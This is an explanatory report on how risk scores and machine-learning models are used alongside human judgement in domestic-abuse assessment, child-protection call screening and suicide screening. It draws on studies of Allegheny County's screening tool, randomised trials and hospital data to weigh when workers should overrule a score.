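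Campbell and colleagues compared murdered women with other abused women. The odds that a woman had believed her partner capable of killing her were 3.3 times as high among the murdered women. The odds ratio was 9.9 for a partner who had tried to choke her, 14.9 for one who had threatened to kill her, and 20.2 for one who had used a weapon on her or threatened her with one. A woman's report of her partner's behaviour may therefore be better evidence of lethal danger than her own judgement of whether he could kill her.

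Campbell's Danger Assessment, a list of 15 questions, combines many of these facts. A score of 4 or more identified 83% of the murdered women but also flagged almost 40% of the others. If about half the murdered women believed that their partner could kill them, the ratio of 3.3 implies that about a quarter of the other women believed it too. A service that relied only on this belief would raise fewer false alarms than the Danger Assessment, but it would miss about half the women who were later killed, compared with 17% for the Danger Assessment.

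If a victim thinks she is in great danger, a worker has good reason to raise her risk grade. But her belief that she is safe is a poor reason to lower a grade based on threats, choking or weapons.

### What hospital records reveal

Workers also miss danger because they don't ask about it. In another case from Roehl and colleagues, a psychiatrist assessed a man for suicide risk, decided he was in no immediate danger and let him go. The man killed his wife and himself within hours. The psychiatrist had not taken into account the domestic violence in the marriage, the wife's recent departure or the man's access to guns. A checklist covering these factors would at least have made the psychiatrist ask about them.

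Records can contain signs of abuse even when nobody has asked about it and the victim has told no one. Hospital records are a promising place to look, because hospitals treat many victims who never go to a refuge. In a study of women murdered by partners in 11 American cities, which Roehl and colleagues cite, only 5% had gone to a domestic violence shelter, but 74% had visited an emergency department in the year before they died.

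*Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence* (Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The records covered 841 women who had gone to one hospital's domestic abuse centre and 5,212 other patients of similar age and ethnic background. One model used structured data, such as diagnoses, medicines and X-rays, another used clinical notes, and a third combined the two. The combined model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for structured data alone.

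A clinician would find it hard to put many of the signs together during a single visit. Painkiller use, chest pain, mental health disorders and frequent scans of the arms and hands were associated with higher predicted risk. Frequent mammograms and cervical screening were associated with lower predicted risk, perhaps because women who attend them have better access to care or are less afraid to seek it.

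The researchers then looked at women who came to the centre in 2023. The combined model had flagged 80.6% of them before they first sought help there, on average 3.7 years earlier. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the model made a new prediction each day a woman had contact with the hospital, and the researchers counted the earliest flag. A woman with many visits therefore had many chances to be flagged, whether or not she was being abused.

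Gu and colleagues don't report how many women in the comparison group the model flagged at least once over the same years. At the chosen threshold, the model's specificity was somewhat above 73%. If each visit carried an independent 27% chance of a false alarm, 79% of women who were not being abused would have had at least one flag after five visits. One woman's visits tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower but could still be high.

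An early flag may also predate the abuse. The researchers labelled every hospital contact of a woman in the abuse group as a case, including contacts several years before she sought help. The model could therefore have learned to flag women at higher risk of later abuse, for example because they lived in poor areas, as well as women whose partners were already abusing them.

The results also don't show how well the model finds women who have told no one. All the women in the training group had gone to the abuse centre, on their own or on a clinician's referral. The researchers tested the model on women who had never gone there, and it reached an AUC of 0.84. But these women had a diagnosis of abuse in their records, so someone in the hospital already knew or suspected. Victims whom no one had identified could appear only in the comparison group, where the study would count a correct flag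 as a false alarm.

Gu and colleagues didn't compare the model's early flags with clinicians' judgement at the time. They removed diagnoses of abuse from the data, along with the parts of X-ray reports that give the reason for the scan. They don't mention removing references to abuse from social workers' notes, so the combined model may sometimes have picked up a suspicion that a worker had already written down. The model based on structured data avoids this problem, and it flagged 68% of the women in advance. This is better evidence that records contain signs of abuse that staff could miss.

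The researchers intend a flag to prompt a sensitive conversation, without labelling the patient as a victim. A refuge or crisis line has no medical records for most of the people who contact it, but it could benefit if hospitals used a model to decide whom to ask about abuse and then referred those who wanted help.

### When a broken leg should overrule the formula

Paul Meehl found that formulas usually predicted at least as well as professionals, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick to the 90%.

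The broken leg almost settles the question by itself, is easy to verify, and is too rare in past cases for the formula to account for it. Crisis line counsellors sometimes hear facts like this. If a texter's first messages get a low score but she then tells the counsellor she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, the counsellor should ignore the score and get help. A fault in the score itself can also justify overruling it, as when Allegheny County's system miscalculated some scores and screeners often disregarded them.

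Most facts that alarm a worker are far from decisive. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not in the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Many patients who take them will still be fine. If staff can record such a fact reliably, it belongs in the formula, which can give it a suitable weight.

Even a threat to kill does not make a killing likely. If a threat made a killing 15 times as likely as the average of 1 in 3,700 recorded incidents in England and Wales, the chance would be only about 1 in 250. Because the harm is so grave, that is a strong reason to offer protection, but a worker who treats each threat as a prediction of murder will nearly always be wrong.

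Workers too often think they have found a rare fact that justifies overruling the score, partly because almost every case has something unusual about it. If there were 30 alarming facts, each present in 3% of cases and independent of the others, about 60% of cases would have at least one. A worker who overruled the score whenever she found one would therefore overrule it in most cases.

She will also find it hard to learn from her mistakes. If she raises a grade and the victim is attacked, she was right, and if nothing happens, she can believe that the extra protection worked. A death confirmed the alarm of the officer whose hair stood up, but a fatality review would never have included the calls where he felt the same and no one died.

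*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* found that information from outside the questionnaire helped more skilled officers and misled less skilled ones.

How often a worker overrules the score matters as well as her skill. Suppose 1,000 callers have low scores and 10 of them are in serious danger. One counsellor raises a caller's risk grade only when she learns of an attempt under way or something equally clear. She raises 4 grades, and 3 of those callers are in danger. Another counsellor raises the grade whenever something worries him. He raises 100 grades, and 4 of those callers are in danger. His judgement adds information too, because 4% of the callers he picks are in danger, compared with 0.7% of the rest. It may be good enough to decide who gets a follow-up call, but not where to send an ambulance.

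Workers can also mistake seemingly good news for a reason to override the score. A worker may lower a woman's risk grade because she has just left her partner, though Roehl and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of severe violence and murder may rise when a woman tries to leave.

A service could test its workers' reasons for disagreeing with a score by asking them to write those reasons down before anyone knows the outcome. It could then take people with the same score and compare how many came to harm among those to whom a given reason applied and those to whom it did not. If a reason proved reliable and came up often enough, the service could add it to the form so that every worker would ask about it.

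## What happens when workers may overrule the score

Spanish officers keep about 95% of the grades that VioGén computes. At the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supervisors have overruled between a quarter and a third of the strongest recommendations based on its risk score. Until February 2019, a software fault gave the hotline's call screeners many wrong scores. Because the county records each score and decision, researchers could check whether staff overruled the scores that were wrong.

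### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania counties must investigate every call that alleges abuse, but they can choose which other calls to investigate. These other calls mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of calls in Allegheny County. For each one, a screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's linked records and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

Allegheny County's tool uses child welfare, court, jail, birth and other records, but not race. It estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of cases, and 20 is the highest risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The first version also predicted repeat calls, but the county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse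 or neglect, according to an April 2024 research summary from its Department of Human Services.

The software sets a default decision at both ends of the scale. If the score is 18 or above and there is a child under 16, it displays a high-risk notice instead of the number and sets the decision to "investigate". The screener then needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the software sets the decision to "close", but the screener can change this to "investigate" without special approval. The high-risk rule has applied since the tool was introduced in August 2016, and the county added the low-risk rule in November 2018. Investigators never see the score.

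Before 2016, screeners could read the same records but had little guidance on how to use them. According to the department, they investigated almost half of the calls that the tool would have scored as lowest-risk and closed a quarter of those it would have scored as highest-risk. These figures show how often screeners would have disagreed with the tool, not how often they were wrong.

### A fault that gave screeners wrong scores

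To compute a score, the software fetched facts about the family from the county's databases during the screening. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several past arrests could count as having none, which would usually make the family's score too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records themselves.

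In a 2022 reanalysis of 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners had seen with scores recomputed from the correct data. They found that 53% of the displayed scores were too low, 24% were too high and the rest were right. Some of the differences had an innocent cause, such as investigators later identifying a different person as the abuser. Most of the errors were small, but they often changed which rule applied. Of the 2,849 calls that should have had a high-risk flag, 1,958 had none, and another 41 calls had a flag they should not have had.

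Screeners did not follow the tool blindly, because their investigation rate for calls with the same displayed score varied with the correct score. When the software displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls for which this was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They also investigated calls that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

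These extra investigations seem justified. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is only partly independent, because investigators could learn about the same family history that had worried the screeners. Nobody knows how many of the closed calls would have led to a case.

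The fault was also not random, because it could lower a score only if the family had a history that the software could omit. Such families may also have sounded more worrying on the phone, so screeners may have responded to the danger without suspecting that the score was wrong.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. In the original study, they investigated 57% of wrongly flagged calls, compared with 66% of all flagged calls, so they did resist some wrong flags. The reanalysis, which adjusted for the screener, the month and the type of allegation, suggested that screeners investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than similar unflagged calls, and that these investigations were less likely to lead to help for the family. This may be automation bias (undue deference to the machine), but 41 calls are too few to be sure.

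De-Arteaga and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep people in the process. Any software can develop a fault, and a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score. In Allegheny, the screeners protected the county against a fault it had not yet discovered. Full automation would not necessarily have been a disaster there. Most calls that lost their flag still had fairly high scores, so a system that investigated the highest-scoring half of calls would have included many of them.

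The researchers think this was possible because screeners could hear the allegation and read the original records, and because many had learned the job without a score. To see whether newer screeners would do as well, Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived with those who had started later. The experienced screeners investigated more often, even for calls with the same score and similar recorded facts, while the newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. The researchers found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at making up for the fault. This is mildly reassuring, though the newer screeners worked beside colleagues who had learned the job without a score.

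### Effects on decisions and racial gaps

The county hired Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Their 2019 report compared trends before and after its introduction, with 17 months of follow-up. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the report suggested that screening had become more accurate, especially for White children, but had too little data to detect most effects reliably.

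A second report by the same evaluators, in 2023, shows why a comparison group matters. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the report found that investigators opened about 20% fewer cases after neglect calls. Cases opened after abuse calls fell by a similar proportion, although the county had to investigate all of those calls whatever the tool predicted. Something other than the tool may therefore have caused both falls.

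Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 neglect calls between 2010 and 2019. They counted a call as a missed case if a screener closed it and a child was removed from home within six months. They defined a false alarm in two ways, as an investigation with no removal within six months and as an investigation that confirmed no allegation. The table gives the number of each per 1,000 calls before and after the tool was introduced.

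| | Black children, before | Black children, after | White children, before | White children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 30 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| False alarms (no removal) | 428 | 412 | 370 | 356 |
| False alarms (nothing confirmed) | 248 | 202 | 217 | 178 |

Both kinds of error became rarer for both groups, which a service can't achieve just by moving its threshold. False alarms became more common among abuse calls over the same period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall among neglect calls. Abuse calls can't provide the same check for missed cases, because screeners can't close them. The fall in missed cases among Black children is only just statistically significant, and removal is an imperfect measure of danger. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool.

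Among the highest-scoring calls, missed cases fell but investigations that did not lead to a removal rose. Among lower-scoring calls, missed cases stayed about the same and false alarms fell.

The racial gap in investigations also narrowed. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall, and by 6 points, or about two-thirds, among the highest-scoring calls. The overall reduction partly faded in later years, but the reduction among the highest-scoring calls lasted. The county's 2024 summary reports an 83% reduction for those calls, a figure taken from an earlier draft of the study. The gap in removals from home fell by about half, though this estimate is less certain.

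The reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues seems to contradict this. They compared screeners' decisions with the decisions that would have followed from the tool's scores alone, with the same share of calls investigated.

| Who decides | Calls about Black children investigated | Other calls investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
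| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By this comparison, the screeners kept the gap smaller. The Pulitzer Center published similar figures for the tool alone and reported advocates' fears that agencies elsewhere might use such tools with little or no human involvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss such a comparison as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. It is still the right comparison for judging how screeners improve on the score. To judge whether the score improves screeners' decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made before and after the tool was introduced, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did.

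The remaining disagreement is about whether the gap changed once screeners had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues had 17 months of data from after its introduction, while Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than three years and compared Black children only with White children. De-Arteaga and colleagues' estimate for calls that deserved a flag also suggested a narrower gap, but was too imprecise to rule out no change.

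Screeners could narrow the gap by neglecting Black children in danger, so a narrower gap doesn't in itself mean better decisions. Missed cases fell for both groups, which is some evidence against that explanation. They fell more among White children (22%, compared with 11% among Black children), which suggests that the tool led screeners to investigate some calls about White children in danger that they would previously have closed.

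All these Allegheny results depend on comparisons over time, but Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who had a score as well as the usual records arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Supervisors can therefore make good use of a score while keeping their discretion, though the trial did not compare different rules on overrides.

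### Whether overrides are a safety net

Agencies often defend an imperfect score by pointing out that a worker can overrule it. This safeguard works only if the worker notices an error, has the information to correct it and is free to act. Workers must also leave sound scores alone often enough that overruling does more good than harm.

Screeners in Allegheny noticed when a family seemed to be in more danger than the score indicated, and so protected many children. The fault behind the low scores still went unnoticed by them and lasted about two and a half years. Overrides can limit the damage in individual cases, but a service also needs to look for patterns in them. A cluster of overrides for low-scoring families with long histories could have led the county to the fault sooner.

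The evidence is strongest on the role of information, because the fault left the original records intact. Screeners would have had much more trouble if the records had been wrong. In Spain, an officer who conducts a poor interview enters incomplete answers and then has to judge the computer's grade using the same incomplete information. A crisis line that scores a texter's messages may have no other record to check the score against until a counsellor starts talking to her.

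Screeners were mostly free to use their own judgement, and supervisors often agreed to close high-scoring calls. But in interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

The premise about sound scores has the least support in Allegheny. In the original study, screeners and supervisors overruled about 43% of wrong flags and 34% of all flags. If the same rates applied to the calls in the reanalysis, they overruled about 18 of the 41 wrong flags and about 300 of the 891 sound ones, or about 17 sound flags for every wrong one. Because wrong flags are rare, workers can be better than chance at choosing which flags to overrule and still overrule mostly sound ones.

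Many of those 300 decisions may have been right. A sound flag means only that the software calculated the score correctly, and a family with a high score may be in no danger or may have been investigated recently. But the fall in missed cases at high scores suggests that screeners had previously closed some calls they should have investigated, so a service can't assume that every reason for closing a high-scoring call is good.

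The evidence from Allegheny is better for letting workers raise a grade than for letting them lower it. Screeners there investigated about 77% of all calls that deserved a flag. If they investigated the same share of the 1,958 calls that had lost their flag, they investigated about 1,500 of them despite scores that were too low. An unnecessary investigation also usually does less harm than a missed case. Spain's rules already let workers raise a grade but not lower it.

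### Too much trust or too little

A worker with automation bias may close a call about a child in danger because the tool did not flag it, or investigate a safe family because the tool flagged them. A worker with algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, ignores a sound score, often after seeing the tool make a mistake. A service that tries to correct one tendency can make the other worse.

Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely more on a machine, while having to answer to others for their decisions makes them rely on it less. People trust a tool less after seeing it repeat a mistake, but use it more willingly if they have some control over its output.

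Workers may also resist errors in one direction more than the other. In Maryland, calculation errors sometimes gave judges the wrong sentencing recommendation. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, resisted scores that were mistakenly low. This may be because people accept an error more readily when it matches what they were already inclined to do.

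*Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that automation bias is common in American child protection. It finds, in national data from 2010 to 2023, that agencies that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more calls, but the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. It attributes this to hotline workers defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation under time pressure. But a lower confirmation rate is only indirect evidence of what workers were thinking. In Allegheny, moreover, investigations that confirmed nothing became rarer.

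A default action probably pushes workers towards the score, especially if they need permission to depart from it. Rittenhouse and colleagues give the high-risk rule much of the credit for the improvements in Allegheny. After the tool arrived, screeners investigated 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%. But a fault kept the flag from appearing on some of these calls, and screeners investigated them at about the same rate as the others, which complicates the explanation. Screeners still saw high scores on most of the calls with missing flags, and that may have been enough to influence them. They may also have started paying more attention to families' histories in general.

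Requiring a reason for an override could discourage overrides, as requiring permission can, because it makes disagreeing with the score more work than agreeing. A service that wants reasons without favouring the score could ask for one whichever way the worker decides. Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval only to close a high-risk call, so its rule pushes workers towards investigation.

When workers see the score may matter too. Allegheny's screeners review the allegation and the family's records before running the tool, which gives them a chance to form their own view. This may have helped them resist wrong scores, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from those of training and access to records. Studies in other settings that asked people for their decision before showing them a machine's advice have had mixed results. Recording workers' views first is a good way to measure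 how much they defer to the score, but it won't necessarily make them defer less.

Explanations could also help or hinder screeners. The Allegheny tool displays no reasons for its score. If it had listed the facts it used, a screener might have noticed that a parent's record was missing, but she might equally have trusted the list and not opened the original file. Without explanations, some screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores.

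Screeners also need to know when their overrides were right. In the past they rarely heard what happened to a child after their decision, unless the child died or nearly died. In its 2024 summary, the county said it planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken decisions, to train new staff in how the tool works, and possibly to display separate scores for different outcomes.

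It is less clear how the tool has changed since then. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it in the present tense in their July 2026 article and call the July 2019 version the most recent. But they used much the same wording in an April 2024 draft, so the article is only weak evidence that the county still used that version, or the same override rules, in 2026.

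## Whether people and scores do better together

To combine workers' judgment with a score, a service can let workers overrule the score, as Allegheny County does. It could also respond whenever either the worker's judgment or the score indicates risk, or only when both do.

A worker may make better decisions with a score than without one, yet still do worse than the score alone. A service that cannot base decisions on a score alone, for legal or ethical reasons, mainly needs to know whether the score improves its workers' decisions. A service that could rely on the score for some decisions, such as the order of a text queue, also needs to know whether workers using the score do better than the score alone.

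### Five ways to combine them

- Either: the service responds if the worker or the score flags a person.
- Both: the service responds only if the worker and the score both flag her.
- Score first, person second: the worker assesses only the people whom the score flags.
- Person first, score as a check: the worker assesses everyone, and the score then picks out some of the people she left unflagged for a second look.
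- Average: the worker gives a graded rating, and the service averages it with the score and flags everyone above a threshold.

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 20 of them are in serious danger. The worker has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, so she correctly flags 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 other people. The score has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, so it correctly flags 14 and wrongly flags 147. Assume their errors are independent, so the score is as likely to miss someone the worker caught as someone she missed.

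The "either" rule misses only the people whom both miss, which is 40% × 30% = 12% of the 20, so it catches 17.6 on average. The "both" rule catches 60% × 70% = 42%, or 8.4 people. The same multiplication gives the false alarms.

| Rule | People flagged | Caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 110 | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Score alone | 161 | 14 | 147 | 9% |
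| Either | 248 | 17.6 | 230 | 7% |
| Both | 23 | 8.4 | 15 | 36% |
| Average | 110 | 16 | 94 | 15% |

The last row assumes that the worker's ratings and the scores follow bell curves, and that the service sets the threshold to flag 110 people, as many as the worker flags alone. Averaging does well here because it uses how high the rating and the score are. The "either" rule flags a caller whose score is barely above the threshold even if the worker is sure she is safe, and the "both" rule misses a caller whose score is just below it even if the worker is extremely worried about her.

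Putting the score first flags the same people as the "both" rule, provided the worker judges them as she would have anyway. She assesses 161 people instead of 1,000, but she never speaks to the six people in danger whom the score missed.

When the worker goes first, she leaves 890 people unflagged, eight of them in danger. The score then flags about 138 of the 890, including 5.6 of the eight. If a colleague reassesses those 138 as accurately as the worker, and independently of her, the service identifies 15.4 of the people in danger in all and raises about 111 false alarms. If the same worker reassesses them and repeats her judgement, she flags no one new.

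All these figures depend on the errors being independent, which they seldom are. Whatever the overlap, though, this equation holds:

caught by either + caught by both = caught by the worker + caught by the score

The worker catches 12 of the 20 people and the score catches 14, a total of 26 that counts anyone caught by both twice. If the score catches everyone the worker catches, the "both" rule catches 12 people and the "either" rule catches 14, a sensitivity of 70%. If every person is caught by at least one of them, the "either" rule catches all 20, a sensitivity of 100%, and the "both" rule catches six. The two cases differ only in whether the worker and the score miss the same people.

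People and scores often make the same mistakes if they rely on the same information. When a caller hides her plan, a counsellor and a model that reads the transcript may both miss it. A score based on old records is more likely to make different mistakes from the counsellor's. Averaging the worker's ratings with the scores also helps less when their mistakes overlap. If the two had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the average would catch about 14 people instead of 16.

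The "either" rule can also look better than it is because it flags more people. If the service lowered the score's threshold until the score alone raised 230 false alarms, it would catch about 16 of the 20. The worker's flags therefore add about 1.6 people, not the 3.6 implied by the table.

### Suicide screening in two hospitals

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared some of these rules by combining face-to-face questions about suicide with a score based on medical records. It covered 120,398 adult visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Nurses asked patients up to six questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and a computer calculated the score without showing it to anyone. Records showed a suicide attempt within 30 days of 205 visits.

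The researchers used a simple statistical model to turn the answers into a risk estimate. This estimate had an AUC of 0.82, the records score 0.73, and the average of the two 0.88. Using the answers for patients who reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the records score for everyone else, gave an AUC of 0.89.

These gains mostly disappeared at the thresholds a hospital might use. The 5% of visits rated riskiest from the answers alone included 73% of those followed by an attempt, compared with 70% to 76% for the combinations. This is probably because most patients answer no to everything, so they can be ranked only by their records. Ranking them raises the AUC, which depends on the whole ranking, but has little effect on which visits are at the top.

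Using the score first also has a drawback. In the Nashville data, if nurses had questioned only the higher-scoring half of patients, they would not have questioned patients at about 26 of the 205 visits. Wilimitis and colleagues think this order could work, but suggest that hospitals already screening everyone might prefer to run the score on patients who screen negative.

The questions and the score each flagged some people the other missed. Of 514 visits followed by an attempt within 180 days, the questions alone put 237 in the riskiest tenth, and the score alone put 73 there. This comparison probably favours the questions, because so many patients gave identical answers that the questions' "riskiest tenth" for 30-day attempts covered about a quarter of visits. Patients flagged only by the score were more often men, and a quarter of them had no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or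 an attempt, compared with 7% of those flagged only by the questions.

In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) tested the "either" and "both" rules on 26,896 emergency visits to an Indian Health Service hospital in the American south-west, where staff asked patients four screening questions. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 of the visits within 90 days.

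| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 17.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Score alone, top 5% | 42.9% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Either, with score in top 5% | 47.8% | 93.4% | 2.7% |
| Both, with score in top 5% | 12.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Score alone, top 25% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 1.2% |
| Either, with score in top 25% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 1.2% |

Flagging a visit when either the questions or a score in the top 5% indicated risk had a sensitivity of 48%, and requiring both had a sensitivity of 13%. If the errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 53% and 8%, so the questions and the score caught the same visits more often than expected by chance. One reason is that the score uses answers patients gave at earlier visits.

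A hospital that used only the questions would catch about 31 more of the 102 visits by adding the score, with about 970 more false alarms. A hospital that used the score alone would catch only about five more by adding the questions, with about 560 more false alarms. These estimates are uncertain because only 55 patients attempted or died by suicide. Asking the questions may also have prevented some attempts, since patients who screened positive got a further assessment.

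The questions predicted attempts better than the score did in Nashville, but worse than the score here. This may be because the hospitals used different questions, and the set used here has never been validated for American Indian patients. Follow-up time may matter too. In Nashville the questions' AUC fell from 0.84 for attempts within a week to 0.77 for attempts within 180 days, while the score's rose slightly. The answers describe how a patient feels now, while the records behind the score describe a risk that changes slowly. A crisis line deciding whether to send an ambulance tonight would probably rely more on the answers, and a clinic planning several months of follow-up would probably rely more on the records.

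Goklish and colleagues favour using the score as a safety net, with the system alerting a clinician to reassess any patient who screens negative but has a high score. The score could also cover the 37% of emergency visits for which staff recorded no screening. They reject using the score first and screening only patients with high scores, even though requiring both flags gave the highest positive predictive value, because it would be unethical to withhold the questions from patients with low scores. New patients may also have too few records for a useful score.

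### Randomised trials in child protection

The hospital studies calculated what a rule would have flagged, so they could not show what workers do when they see a score, or whether anyone is safer as a result.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado. Teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score like Allegheny's for each child. The score was based on the family's history with child protection, not on the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and each family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

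The researchers tracked the children using statewide hospital records. Children whose team could see a score had 21% fewer admissions for injury, or about 3 fewer for every 100 children. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm. In an earlier abstract, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction.

The main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a change that would happen by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and simply counting the visits gave a weaker result. The most striking result was a fall in the share of children with extremely high harm, from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but this analysis was not part of the original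 plan.

When teams had the score, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators who visited the families without seeing the scores found an injury about 11% of the time when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate also had slightly less harm afterwards.

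A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which mentioned custody, siblings and changes in the family's circumstances more often when the teams had a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant given that history. Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. But a reminder to look at the family's history might have had some of the same effect without a score.

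The teams also changed how they treated Black children with below-average scores. Without the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. The gap almost vanished when they had the score. The sample had only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

State law ruled out a trial to test whether the score would have done even better without the workers, so Grimon and Mills estimated this from the families whose teams had no score. They imagined a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, about the same share as the teams investigated. Where the rule and the team agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. Where only the rule would have investigated,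 they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

These assumptions favour the score because they never penalise it for skipping an investigation. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is therefore moderately good evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions, but only weak evidence that teams with the score did better than the score alone.

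A default like Allegheny's, which sets high-scoring calls to "investigate", might have added little in Larimer County. Among children with the top score whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score and 0.1 above when it could. Teams that saw the score had apparently already chosen to investigate most of the children whom such a default would have protected.

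In the trial by Baron and colleagues, unlike in Larimer County, supervisors directed more help to the highest-risk children, and later referrals clearly fell. Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial at another Colorado agency. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool in that trial cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%, and staff relied on it less when they had better information from other sources. The trial was too small to show whether children were safer, partly because of the pandemic. It also assigned the score to teams by the day, so a family referred more than once could be in different groups.

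### Suggested replies at a Dutch helpline

The trial closest to a crisis line's work tested a tool that helps counsellors reply rather than one that grades risk. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) ran it at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, and reported it in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*. When a counsellor clicked a button during a chat, the tool searched 3,816 past chats that callers had rated positively. It showed the five most similar moments and what the counsellor in each of those chats had written next.

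The researchers randomly assigned 27 counsellors to use the tool and 21 to work without it. After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.5 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The researchers had wanted 74 counsellors, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It also measured counsellors' confidence rather than callers' safety.

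Counsellors often used the tool at the wrong moment. Of 180 uses that the researchers could analyse, only 64 came at a point where a suggestion could have helped. Many of the others came after the counsellor had replied, perhaps because counsellors were testing the tool before trusting it. Two of the researchers judged that the tool offered something useful in 53 of the 64 well-timed uses, and counsellors used all or part of a suggestion in 36 of those.

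Counsellors using the tool replied in about 44 seconds on average, compared with 47 seconds in other chats, which is no clear difference. The chats in which they used it lasted 14 minutes longer, but the tool may not be the reason. Counsellors may have turned to it in difficult chats, and a longer chat offers more chances to click the button.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better partner

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone.

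Suppose a worker and a score disagree about 100 people, and the score is right about 70 of them. Always following the score gives 70 correct decisions. If the worker sides with herself half the time, but with no sense of when she is right, she gets 15 right when she sides with herself and 35 when she sides with the score. Her total of 50 beats the 30 she would have got alone, but it is well short of 70. To beat the score, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. (In practice a service would count a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so it might accept less from a worker who only raises grades.)

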